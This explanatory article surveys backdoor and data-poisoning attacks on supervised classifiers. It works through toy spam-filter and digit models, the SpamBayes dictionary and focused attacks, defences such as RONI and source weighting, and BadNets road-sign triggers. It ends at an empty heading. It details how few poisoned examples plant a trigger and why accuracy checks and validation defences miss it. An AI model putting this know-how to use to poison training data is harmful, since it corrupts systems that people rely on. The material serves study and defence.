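# Backdoors and blind spots in supervised classifiers

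## How a classifier learns and where an attacker can interfere

A supervised classifier is a model that learns from examples with known answers to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a road-sign reader sorts camera images into stop signs, speed limits and so on. A training procedure derives the sorting rule from the examples, so anyone who can influence the examples or the procedure can influence the rule. An attacker could use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the answer whenever a chosen mark is present. An attacker who has no part in the training can still search the finished model for inputs that it gets wrong. Research on such attacks took shape in the mid-2000s, mostly around spam filters and network intrusion detectors. Backdoors of this kind entered the literature in 2017.

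### Learning from labelled examples

A labelled example is an input paired with the class that somebody has assigned to it. The computer needs the input as a list of numbers, called its features. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the spam filter SpamBayes as a running case. Each feature in SpamBayes records whether a particular word or other token appears in the message. For a small greyscale picture, the features can be the brightnesses of the pixels, so a 28 by 28 picture has 784 features.

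The model contains adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. Given an input, a typical classifier computes a probability for each class and outputs the most likely one. The loss is a penalty for how poorly the model's output on one example matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. This loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01.

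Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example number i. Some authors, among them Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the sum without dividing by n, which changes the scale of L and leaves the best weights where they were. The usual way of finding good weights is gradient descent. The procedure works out in which direction a small change of θ would lower L fastest (minus the gradient, ∇L), takes a short step that way, and repeats:

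θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The step size η is the learning rate. With a large training set, each step uses only a batch, a small random sample whose average loss approximates the average over the whole set.

Every example enters L with the same coefficient, 1/n, and the formula has no term for who supplied it. In a training set of 8,000, an example from an anonymous stranger counts as much as one that the owner checked personally. The consequences of this equal weighting are easiest to see in a spam filter. Equally weighted examples can still differ in how much they change the model. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) notes that large errors go with large gradients, while examples that the model already gets right contribute almost nothing to the next step. A handful of examples that contradict the current rule can therefore move the model's weights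 more than their number suggests.

### A picture with two features

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shows white strokes on a black background. Suppose a classifier has to tell zeros from ones using only two features of each picture, the brightness at the centre and the brightness in the bottom-right corner, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The centre is dark in a zero, which has a hole there, and bright in a one, which has a stroke there. No digit reaches the corner, so it is always dark. On a graph with centre brightness on the horizontal axis and corner brightness on the vertical axis, the zeros sit at the left end of the bottom edge, the ones sit at the right end, and the rest is empty.

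Let the classifier compute a score,

score = centre − 0.5 + w · corner,

and answer "one" when the score is positive. With w = 0 the answer changes along a vertical line at centre = 0.5. That line is the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the answer switches from one class to another. With 784 features it is a surface in 784 dimensions, and for a neural network it can curve.

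Now an attacker adds some pictures of ones with a white square painted in the corner, and labels them "zero". On the graph these land at the top right. Gradient descent lowers their loss by pushing w below zero. At w = −1, a one with centre brightness 0.9 and a fully white corner scores 0.9 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.6, and the classifier calls it a zero. The boundary now leans: it still crosses the bottom edge at 0.5, but at the top it has moved out to 1.5, past the right-hand edge of the graph, so every picture with a fully white corner comes out as a zero. For ordinary pictures nothing has changed, because their corner brightness is 0 and w times 0 is 0. For the same reason no ordinary example resists the change. Its loss is the same whatever w is. (A real training run would nudge the 0.5 as well, since the attacker's pictures pull on every weight.)

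This is a simple example of a backdoor, a learned rule that gives the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present and leaves other answers as they were. The trigger here is the white square, but it can also be a word, a sticker or a faint pattern. The examples that the attacker added, altered or relabelled are the poisoned examples. Their number is the poison count, and their share of the training set is the poison fraction. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a similar explanation for full-sized networks. Ideally, an attacker would add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. But the user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the existing weights, and training on poisoned examples finds weights that do this. In the two-feature example, w is the whole trigger detector.

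### What held-out accuracy covers

Developers check a classifier on held-out data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. The share that the model classifies correctly is its accuracy, also called clean accuracy to stress that no test input contains a trigger. The check assumes that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the training set, an assumption Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. When this holds, a good held-out score is evidence about average performance, but not about performance on kinds of input missing from the held-out data.

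In the two-feature picture this is exact, because all held-out digits have black corners, so classifiers with w = 0, w = −1 and w = 50 get identical scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a situation underspecified and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. They showed that it is common even without an attacker. They varied choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed, in production-grade training pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The resulting models did equally well on held-out data but differed from one another when tested on other kinds of input. A backdoor attacker deliberately selects one of these equally good models, a choice that ordinary training makes more or less arbitrarily.

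Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has arranged for a small change to an application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, to guarantee approval, and it sells that knowledge to applicants. Random spot checks on ordinary applications will almost never hit the right digits. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the user likewise accepts the model only if its accuracy on held-out examples reaches some target. The attacker must meet that target without access to those examples. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, adds that the attacker gains control of the whole region of inputs that carry the trigger, while accuracy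 monitoring still looks normal.

A test is less reliable when the developer draws the held-out examples from a pool that the attacker has already poisoned. Some of those examples may carry both the trigger and the false label, and the test then counts the backdoor's answers on them as correct.

### Backdoors and plain damage

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor, so researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) excludes inputs that already belong to that class. Including them would inflate the rate, because an accurate model with no backdoor would also classify them that way.

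Their experiment compares a backdoor with a cruder kind of poisoning that only lowers accuracy. They used 8,000 MNIST digits for training and 2,000 for testing. For the cruder attack, called label flipping, they gave a random share of the training pictures random wrong labels. For the backdoor, they stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square into the bottom-right corner of some training pictures and relabelled those as zeros. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier much like the one in the two-feature picture, scored 90.05% after clean training. Label flipping lowered its accuracy to 87.65% when 5% of the training pictures were poisoned and to 83.00% at 20%. The backdoor at 5% left accuracy at 90.10%, one test picture better than clean training, and the classifier labelled 98.56% of the pictures with the square as zeros.

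*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), draws much the usual textbook distinction between plain damage, which shows up in ordinary metrics, and a backdoor, which does not. Khan and Abusaqer's results are somewhat less clear-cut. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and involves no gradient descent, lost at most 0.75 percentage points on MNIST even with a fifth of its labels wrong, a drop that a developer could easily overlook. One backdoored model, a linear support vector machine trained on pictures of clothing, lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. The attack success rates were more clear-cut, with none below 96.67% across two datasets, three types of model and three poison fractions. Because the models were small and the trigger was very conspicuous, these figures show how easily a backdoor can take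 hold but probably overstate how well the attack would work in harder settings.

Random label flipping and backdoors differ more reliably in purpose than in visibility. An attacker who flips labels at random wants the classifier to fail, perhaps so that its owner switches it off, whereas one who plants a backdoor needs the owner to keep using the classifier.

### Before training and after it

The division between attacks on training and attacks on a trained model goes back to Barreno and colleagues, who called them causative and exploratory. A causative attack alters the training process by influencing the training data, while an exploratory attack probes the learner or analyses it offline, without affecting training. They also distinguished integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs accepted as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless.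 Either kind can be targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate. In 2011, Huang and colleagues restated the scheme, added attacks on privacy, and modelled attack and defence as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data on which the model will later be used. Exploratory attacks do not use the first procedure.

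Backdoor attacks fall on both sides of this division, because the attacker has to corrupt the training and later present an input with the trigger on it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts them in a separate class from attacks that need only the training data.

The typical attack on a finished model uses an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. In the two-feature picture, a faintly drawn one with centre brightness 0.55 is classified as a "zero" if the attacker dims the centre to 0.45. Real classifiers have many more features to adjust, and the changes can be too small for a person to notice. A blind spot is a region of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and that ordinary training and test data do not reveal. Huang and colleagues already wrote of attackers searching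 a classifier for its "blind-spots". Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in an honestly made model. An attacker who relies on these bugs can use only the ones the model happens to have, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger. The two attacks differ more in how the error arises than in the error itself. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an input with a sufficiently small trigger can count as an adversarial example for the backdoored model.

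What an attacker can do depends on the foothold.

| Foothold | What the attacker can change | When | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some labels | The class attached to an example, while the input stays as it was | Before training | A hired annotator; a user who marks email as spam |
| Some examples | Inputs that the attacker adds or alters, often with their labels | Before training or retraining | Anyone whose emails, uploads or web pages enter the training set |
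| The order of the data | Which examples arrive when, and in which batch | During training | Whoever controls storage or data-loading software |
| The whole training process | Data, settings, random starting values and final weights | From the start of training until delivery | An outside training company; the publisher of a downloadable model |
| The finished model, white-box | Only the inputs submitted to it, chosen with knowledge of the weights | After training | Anyone with a copy of the model |
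| The finished model, black-box | Only the inputs submitted to it, chosen by watching the outputs | After training | Any user of the service |

An attacker who controls some training examples may not control their labels. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a person, because the attacker has altered only the input or because somebody else does the labelling. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) consider clean-label attacks the more realistic threat, and found that researchers had rarely tested defences against them. An attacker's control over the examples can also be limited. Huang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can insert a few examples with any content, as a spammer can, from one who can alter every example but only by a limited amount, like someone adding traffic to a network that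 a detector monitors.

The order of the data can affect training, even though L is the same in whatever order the losses are added. Gradient descent takes its steps one batch at a time, and its theory assumes that the batches are random samples. Shumailov and colleagues observe that hardly anyone tests or enforces this randomness, and that attack code could sit in the operating system, the disk or the software that does the sampling.

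An attacker has the most power when they control the whole training process, but they may need to control very little of it. For one family of models, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test of the weights and training data can then distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly.

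Authors use "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues apply both terms to the person trying to detect a backdoor. In the table's narrower sense, white-box access means knowing the weights, and black-box access means only being able to submit inputs and see outputs. An attacker with black-box access often trains a surrogate model to imitate the hidden one and develops the attack on the surrogate.

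Supplying a few examples is the easiest of these methods for an outsider. Goldblum and colleagues remark that dataset makers often invite strangers in, whereas conventional computer security tries to keep them out. An attacker can leave corrupted data on the web for an automated collector to pick up, or send it directly to a system that learns from what it receives, such as a spam filter.

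## A spam filter that counts every labelled message equally

A toy spam filter with two adjustable weights is enough to show why a handful of poisoned messages can succeed among thousands of clean ones. The filter gives each message a score,

score = wx + vt,

and calls the message spam when the score is positive. The feature x stands for all the ordinary cues together. It is +1 when a message looks like spam and −1 when it looks legitimate. The feature t is 1 when the message contains one particular rare word and 0 when it doesn't. Labels are +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. In clean mail the ordinary cue always matches the label, and the rare word never occurs.

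The attacker wants spam that contains the rare word to reach the inbox. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) describes such an attack, with a special character as the trigger instead of the toy filter's rare word. The attacker adds the trigger to typical spam and gets these messages into the training set with the label "not spam". The attacker could supply the false labels by sending the messages to accounts they control and clicking "not spam".

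### Solving for the two weights

With n clean messages and m poisoned ones, training chooses w and v to minimise

L = n(w − 1)² + m(w + v + 1)² + λ(w² + v²).

The first term is the squared error on clean mail. Clean spam scores w against a target of 1, and clean legitimate mail scores −w against a target of −1, so the squared error is the same for both. The second term is the squared error on poisoned messages, which score w + v but are falsely labelled −1. The last term, known as regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. It keeps a feature's weight small when there is little evidence for it.

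The clean messages' term does not contain v. When n is much larger than m and λ, that term holds w close to 1, and v only has to minimise m(v + 2)² + λv². Setting the derivative to zero gives v = −2m/(m + λ), so spam with the rare word scores

w + v ≈ 1 − 2m/(λ + m) = (λ − m)/(λ + m).

The score turns negative, and the spam gets through, once m exceeds about λ. This approximate threshold doesn't depend on the number of clean messages. The exact threshold is m = λn/(n + 2λ), which is 9.98 for n = 10,000 and λ = 10. Legitimate mail containing the word scores about −1 + v and is still classified as legitimate, so the filter now passes every message containing the word.

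For comparison, suppose the attacker mislabels spam but leaves out the rare word. These messages contradict the clean spam directly. Ignoring the penalty, L becomes n(w − 1)² + m(w + 1)², and the best weight is w = (n − m)/(n + m). This stays positive until the attacker outnumbers the clean data, and at that point the filter gets every clean message wrong, which its owner would notice. (A filter with an adjustable constant in its score would give way sooner, when the poisoned messages outnumber the clean spam alone.)

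The exact solutions for n = 10,000 and λ = 10 are as follows.

| Poisoned messages | Spam with the rare word | Ordinary spam | Ordinary spam, if the poison lacks the rare word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 5 | +0.33 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 32 | −0.52 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| 100 | −0.82 | 0.997 | 0.98 |

The 32 messages make up 0.3% of the training set. They lower the score of ordinary spam from 0.999 to 0.997 and leave clean accuracy at 100%. With a million clean messages, the same 32 would still give −0.52.

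### When the attacker needs a count and when a fraction

This result depends on whether the penalty's weight grows with the number of messages, n. Summing or averaging the loss makes no difference without a penalty, but it does with one. Minimising the average loss plus c(w² + v²) is equivalent to minimising the summed loss with λ = cn, because multiplying everything by n turns the average into a sum. With c = 0.001, the attacker needs about 10 messages against 10,000 clean ones, and about 1,000 against a million. Both versions count every message equally, but with the average loss the attacker needs a roughly fixed fraction of the messages, about c, instead of a fixed number.

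Clean messages that contain the rare word have a similar effect. If there are j of them, each adds about v² to the loss, and the attacker needs m to exceed λ + j. If the word appears in one message in a thousand, j grows with the size of the training set, and the attacker again has to supply a fraction of the training set. The attacker therefore does best with a trigger word that nobody uses.

The attacker needs far fewer poisoned messages if t counts how often the word occurs. One poisoned message that repeats the word r times has the same effect as r² messages that contain it once, provided that the attacker's later spam also repeats it r times. With λ = 10, one message containing the word four times is enough, and later spam that also contains it four times scores (10 − 16)/(10 + 16) = −0.23. The attacker can also repeat the word more often in later spam than in the poisoned messages.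 After five poisoned messages that each contain the word once, v is about −0.67, so the filter still catches spam containing the word once, but spam containing it twice scores −0.33 and gets through.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved a general version of this. Their linear classifier minimises a summed loss multiplied by a constant C, plus a fixed penalty, so C plays the role of 1/λ. If the attacker knows an input direction that clean data never use, one poisoned example of length greater than 1/√C is sure to plant the backdoor. In the toy filter, the corresponding condition is r > √λ. They also proved that when the poisoned example lies wholly in the unused direction, the best classifier classifies clean inputs exactly as it would have without the poison.

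An attacker who knows no unused direction can pick one at random. In a space with many dimensions it will be nearly at right angles to all the clean examples. The poisoned example must then be longer than

½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where R is the greatest length of a clean example and τ is a bound on how closely any of them lines up with the chosen direction (the cosine of the angle). With τ = 0 this reduces to 1/√C. With τ above zero n comes back in, since each clean example resists a little. The bound seems to be pessimistic in practice. On Spambase, a set of word-frequency data with about 2,000 training emails, Peinemann and colleagues added a single example no longer than the longest clean one. The resulting classifier gave the attacker's label to every test email that carried the trigger. They did not study whether a data-cleaning step would have caught the example.

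### Giving strangers less weight

The obvious remedy for equal weighting is to count messages from untrusted senders only q times as much as trusted ones, with q between 0 and 1. The poisoned term becomes qm(w + v + 1)², and everything above holds with qm in place of m, so the attacker now needs more than λ/q messages. With λ = 10 and q = 0.1, this threshold rises from 10 to 100 messages, which would seriously hinder an attacker with a few accounts but barely hinder one with a botnet. If the filter counts repetitions, the attacker can cancel this discount by writing the word slightly more than three times as often. Only q = 0 removes the attack, but the filter then learns nothing from untrusted senders.

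That would be a loss, because honest users sometimes teach the filter the same kind of rule. For example, subscribers may keep moving a newsletter that reads like spam out of the spam folder. Its messages have x = +1, contain an unusual name, and carry the label "legitimate". The toy filter can't distinguish them from poison, so any q that slows the attacker slows the subscribers by the same factor.

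Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compute a separate weight for each source instead of discounting all strangers alike. Their learner has a small trusted dataset. For each source i, the method searches the available models for the one whose average loss differs most between that source's data and the trusted data. They call this largest difference the discrepancy, dᵢ. The method then chooses weights αᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, to minimise

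Σ αᵢdᵢ + κ · √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i and κ is a tuning constant. The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours spreading the weight over as many examples as possible. A very large κ brings back equal weighting.

In one set of experiments, they divided photographs of animals into 60 groups of 500. They trusted one group and corrupted some or all of the other 59, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 30 groups corrupted, the method clearly beat training on all the data equally in 370 of 510 comparisons (85 yes-or-no questions, each tested with six kinds of corruption) and was never clearly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it did as well as training on the trusted group alone.

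None of the six corruptions was a backdoor, and the definition of discrepancy suggests that a backdoor would be much harder to detect. If a source matches the trusted data except for a share ε of poisoned examples, no model's error rate on that source can differ from its error rate on the trusted data by more than ε. A source with 1% poison therefore looks nearly as good as a clean one and keeps most of its weight. The method should do better against an attacker whose account sends only poisoned examples.

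### Poisoning SpamBayes

The attacker in the toy example gets spam into the training set labelled "legitimate". In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied a weaker attacker, whose emails always enter training labelled as spam. They tried to make SpamBayes, a real filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, block legitimate mail. Their attacks are therefore not backdoors like the one in the toy example, although one comes close.

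SpamBayes has no training loss to minimise. It counts. Let S and H be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and Sₖ and Hₖ the numbers of each that contain the token k, usually a word. The raw spam score of the token is

Pₖ = (Sₖ/S) / (Sₖ/S + Hₖ/H).

A token found only in spam scores 1, and one found only in legitimate mail scores 0. For tokens with little evidence, the filter pulls the score towards a prior guess a:

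fₖ = (s·a + Nₖ·Pₖ) / (s + Nₖ), with Nₖ = Sₖ + Hₖ.

To classify a message, SpamBayes selects up to 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines their scores into one number between 0 and 1 using a standard statistical test devised by Ronald Fisher. By default, a result of up to 0.15 means legitimate, above 0.9 means spam, and anything in between means unsure.

Equal weighting here means that each email adds one to the counts for its tokens, whoever sent it. The constant s plays the same role as λ in the toy filter. If a word never occurs in clean mail and the attacker gets m emails containing it labelled legitimate, its score is s·a/(s + m), which doesn't depend on the number of clean emails. SpamBayes would combine that score with those of other tokens in the message, so a working backdoor would probably need a trigger made of many rare words. Nelson and colleagues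 did not test this, but they remark that attack emails labelled legitimate could be more powerful than their own and could put spam in a user's inbox.

Their first attack, the dictionary attack, uses emails that contain tens of thousands of words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, all those words look more like spam. Suppose the filter had already trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. A word that occurs in ten of the legitimate emails and in no spam starts with a raw score of 0, which rises to 0.91 after 101 attack emails. A common word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate and 500 spam emails only goes from 0.20 to 0.23. Huang and colleagues point out that rare tokens are the easiest to shift because few emails support their scores, but they are also less likely to occur in the next message. An attacker who wants to block mail in general has to balance the two. A backdoor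 attacker can use a rare word because they write the later message themselves.

Nelson and colleagues used a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around the mail of the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails (about 1% of the training set) made from a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would gain nothing from a filter with that error rate. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage, since it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

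The 1% figure understates the attacker's effort. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack emails contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset. SpamBayes counts messages equally but doesn't limit how many token scores one message can change. Equal counting is therefore only part of the weakness here, and a cap on message length would weaken this form of the attack.

The focused attack blocks one expected email. For instance, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from being seen sends spam full of the rival's company name, products and employees' names. The attacker usually has to guess the email's wording. With 300 attack emails aimed at a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the target's tokens changed the classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half of the tokens guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets. Partial guesses work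 because the guessed tokens' spam scores rise a lot, while the other tokens' scores fall only slightly as the total number of spam emails grows.

### Why a validation check misses a backdoor

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests every incoming message before the filter learns from it. RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool, trains the filter once with the new message and once without it, and compares the errors on the validation set. After five such trials, it rejects the message if the average increase in errors is large.

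RONI worked perfectly against dictionary attacks in a small trial. Each kind of attack email made the filter misclassify, on average, at least 6.8 legitimate messages it had previously got right, while none of 120 ordinary spam emails caused more than 4.4 such errors. A threshold between the two figures caught all the attack emails and no others. But RONI could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because they affect how the filter classifies a future message, which may not resemble anything in the validation set.

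The toy backdoor escapes RONI for the same reason, and more completely. Take 20 clean training messages with λ = 10. Adding one poisoned message lowers w from 0.67 to 0.62, which is still positive, so the filter makes no errors on 50 clean validation messages before or after. The damage is all in v, which does not affect clean messages because they have t = 0. Even a validation message with the rare word would not help much, because a single poisoned message leaves the score of such spam at +0.47. It takes several poisoned messages to reverse the classification, and RONI tests them one at a time. If the pool is already poisoned, RONI may even favour a new message because it helps the filter reproduce a false label.

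Their second defence resets the two thresholds after each round of training, since an attack that raises all scores should leave their order intact. With this defence, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam under a dictionary attack, but it marked almost all real spam as unsure. In the toy backdoor with 32 poisoned messages, spam with the rare word scores −0.52 and ordinary legitimate mail about −1, so a threshold of −0.75 would separate them. But any threshold between about −1 and +1 sorts clean mail perfectly, so clean mail gives the defender no reason to choose one that low. The defender would have to look for the trigger instead of only resetting thresholds.

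### Spare capacity as a rival explanation

Manoj and Blum explain backdoors without using the weights on examples. They measure how much a family of models can memorise beyond the task it is supposed to learn. This memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, to which the family can attach labels in every possible combination while still classifying ordinary data correctly. In the toy filter the capacity is 1, because messages with the rare word form such a set, and the choice of v can make the filter label them all spam or all legitimate without affecting clean mail. Without the feature t the capacity is 0, and the attacker must again outnumber the clean data.

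They proved that if the capacity is at least 1 for the inputs that a trigger can produce, an attacker can succeed with enough poisoned examples, however many clean ones there are. They also proved that if the capacity is 0, no attack meets their conditions for success. The theorems assume two roughly balanced classes and a learner that picks a classifier with the fewest training errors.

A model's capacity depends on how much room the data leave unused, so even a model with many weights may have none. A linear classifier with d features has a capacity of at least d − s when the clean data occupy only s dimensions. If the clean data fill a solid convex region in all d dimensions, a linear classifier through the origin has zero capacity. When d is far larger than s, a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know which features are unused.

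The toy filter provides a way to test the two explanations against each other. With the penalty set to zero, w = 1 and v = −2 fit every message exactly, clean and poisoned, and spam with the rare word scores −1 after a single poisoned message. Giving the poisoned messages a weight of 0.1 or 0.001 doesn't change the solution, because the loss on every message is already zero. Equal weighting is therefore not the weakness of a learner that can fit its whole training set, and no positive weight is a remedy. With a penalty, the weight does matter, but only through the ratio qm/λ.

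This favours Manoj and Blum on whether a backdoor can exist, but their theory is less informative about how many poisoned examples it needs. The number in their guarantee grows with the complexity of the model family, and Peinemann and colleagues object that it can be very large where one example would do. Experiments on large language models have since measured the number needed directly. The dictionary attack, by contrast, does not need spare capacity, because it works on words that clean mail also uses. Its effect therefore depends on the number of attack emails relative to clean ones.

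A learner could remove the spare capacity by capping w² + v². In the toy filter, fitting clean mail requires a sum of 1, whereas fitting the poison as well requires 1 + 4 = 5. A learner with the cap set at 1 cannot fit a poisoned training set exactly, so its failure is a warning of poisoning. Manoj and Blum proved the general version for triggers smaller than the gap between the clean data and the decision boundary, given enough clean and poisoned examples. The warning is clear only if clean data can be fitted without error, which is rarely true of real mail. The cap would also stop the filter from learning the newsletter exception.

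### Turning down the weight on poisoned examples

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, varied the weight directly. They trained classifiers to minimise

loss on clean examples + β · loss on poisoned examples + λ · penalty,

and raised β from 0, where the poison has no effect, to 1, where it counts like everything else. For each β they measured the loss on test inputs with the trigger, and they call the resulting graph a backdoor learning curve. In the toy filter β is simply q. But a real defender has to guess which sources are bad and will discount some honest examples too, while the experimenters knew exactly which examples were poisoned. Their curves therefore show source weighting at its best.

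In the toy filter, the backdoor takes over when βm = λ. With 32 poisoned messages, this happens at β = 0.03 for λ = 1, at β = 0.31 for λ = 10, and only at the full weight of 1 for λ = 32. Cinà and colleagues found this pattern in a two-dimensional example and then in image classifiers, including logistic regression and support vector machines, trained to distinguish pairs such as sevens and ones or airplanes and frogs. Weakly penalised classifiers learned the backdoor while the poisoned examples still had little weight, and strongly penalised ones learned it slowly. Classifiers learned it faster as that weight increased when there were more poisoned examples or the trigger was larger or more visible, much as raising m or r does in the toy filter.

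Cinà and colleagues also found a range of settings in which clean accuracy was high and the backdoor hardly worked. In the toy filter, any λ well above m and well below n achieves this, because thousands of messages support the ordinary cue and only a few support the rare word. They recommend making the penalty as strong as possible while keeping accuracy acceptable. The advice is easy to follow, but the defender doesn't know m, and the safe range shrank when the experimenters used larger triggers.

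The 2021 workshop version of the paper covered only simpler models and left deep networks as an open question. The 2024 version tested two standard image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, fine-tuned on ten classes of photographs. With 5% poison, ResNet18 reached an attack success rate of 42% and a clean accuracy of 95.9% after ten passes through the data. ResNet50 reached 81% and 98.8% after fifty passes, so the larger network, which was trained for longer, was both more accurate and easier to backdoor. With 15% poison, the attack success rate was between 88% and 95% for all the networks.

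The weight had a more striking effect. Cinà and colleagues report the steepness of each curve on a compressed scale, and undoing the compression gives the fall in loss on triggered images. For the ResNet18 above, the loss fell by about 1.4 when β rose from 0 to 0.01, and by about 6.5 when it rose from 0 to 1. For the ResNet50, it fell by roughly 8 and 10. So at a hundredth of the normal weight, the poisoned examples already had about a fifth of their full effect on the first network and more than three quarters on the second. A fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean that an attack succeeds, and they report success rates only at full weight. Still, it looks as if a defender using a large network would have to discount suspect sources by far more than a factor of a hundred to gain much protection, and the honest contributors among them would then contribute very little to its training.

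## A road-sign classifier that misreads signs bearing a sticker

The backdoor in the toy spam filter sits in a single spare weight. The founding experiments on backdoors in neural networks date from 2017. In August, Gu and colleagues showed that training on poisoned images can put the same kind of backdoor into a full-sized network, and they called the result a BadNet. Their attacker controls the whole training process. A few months later, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considered a much weaker attacker, who can only add some photographs to somebody else's training set.

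### Poisoning a digit reader

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture to pick out local patterns such as edges, followed by two fully connected layers, which combined the results into a score for each digit. When trained without the attack, the network classified 99.5% of test pictures correctly.

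The attacker first chose a trigger, either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom-right corner. The attacker then copied a random share of the training pictures, stamped the trigger on the copies, gave them false labels, and trained the network on the clean pictures and the copies together. In some runs the training error did not settle until the attacker changed the step size or the batch size, which only someone in charge of the training could do.

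In the simplest version, the attacker labels triggered pictures of one digit as another digit. For each of the 90 possible pairs, the network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the triggered test pictures, and its error on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A harder version relabels each digit as the next one up, so the network has to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. The network gave the intended wrong answer for 99.44% of triggered pictures, and its error on clean ones was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. The attack worked when 10% of the training pictures were poisoned. Larger fractions made the backdoor more reliable but slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

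### A yellow square on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a standard network that finds and classifies objects in a photograph, to sort American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The dataset contained 8,612 images, with a box drawn around each sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted the trigger near the bottom of the sign, using the box to position and scale it. They then relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained one network for each trigger.

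| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

It is roughly true, as Gu and colleagues emphasise, that average clean accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class that received the false labels, fell by between 4 and 12 points. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop in the bomb network, but only by comparing it with a network without the backdoor.

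In a second version, the attacker gives signs of any class a random wrong label. With the yellow square as the trigger, the poisoned network classified only 1.3% of the triggered signs correctly. The honest network classified 82.0% of them correctly, so the poisoned network's errors were not simply due to the square covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues do not give the poison fraction for road signs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) repeated this version in *Fine-Pruning* and added a poisoned copy of every training image, so half of their training set was poison.

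Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network had been trained only on pasted squares, but it classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph of one sign is weak evidence of how often the attack would work from a moving car. A sticker can also fool an unpoisoned network, but the attacker then has to work out a special pattern for the sticker.

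### What the network stores

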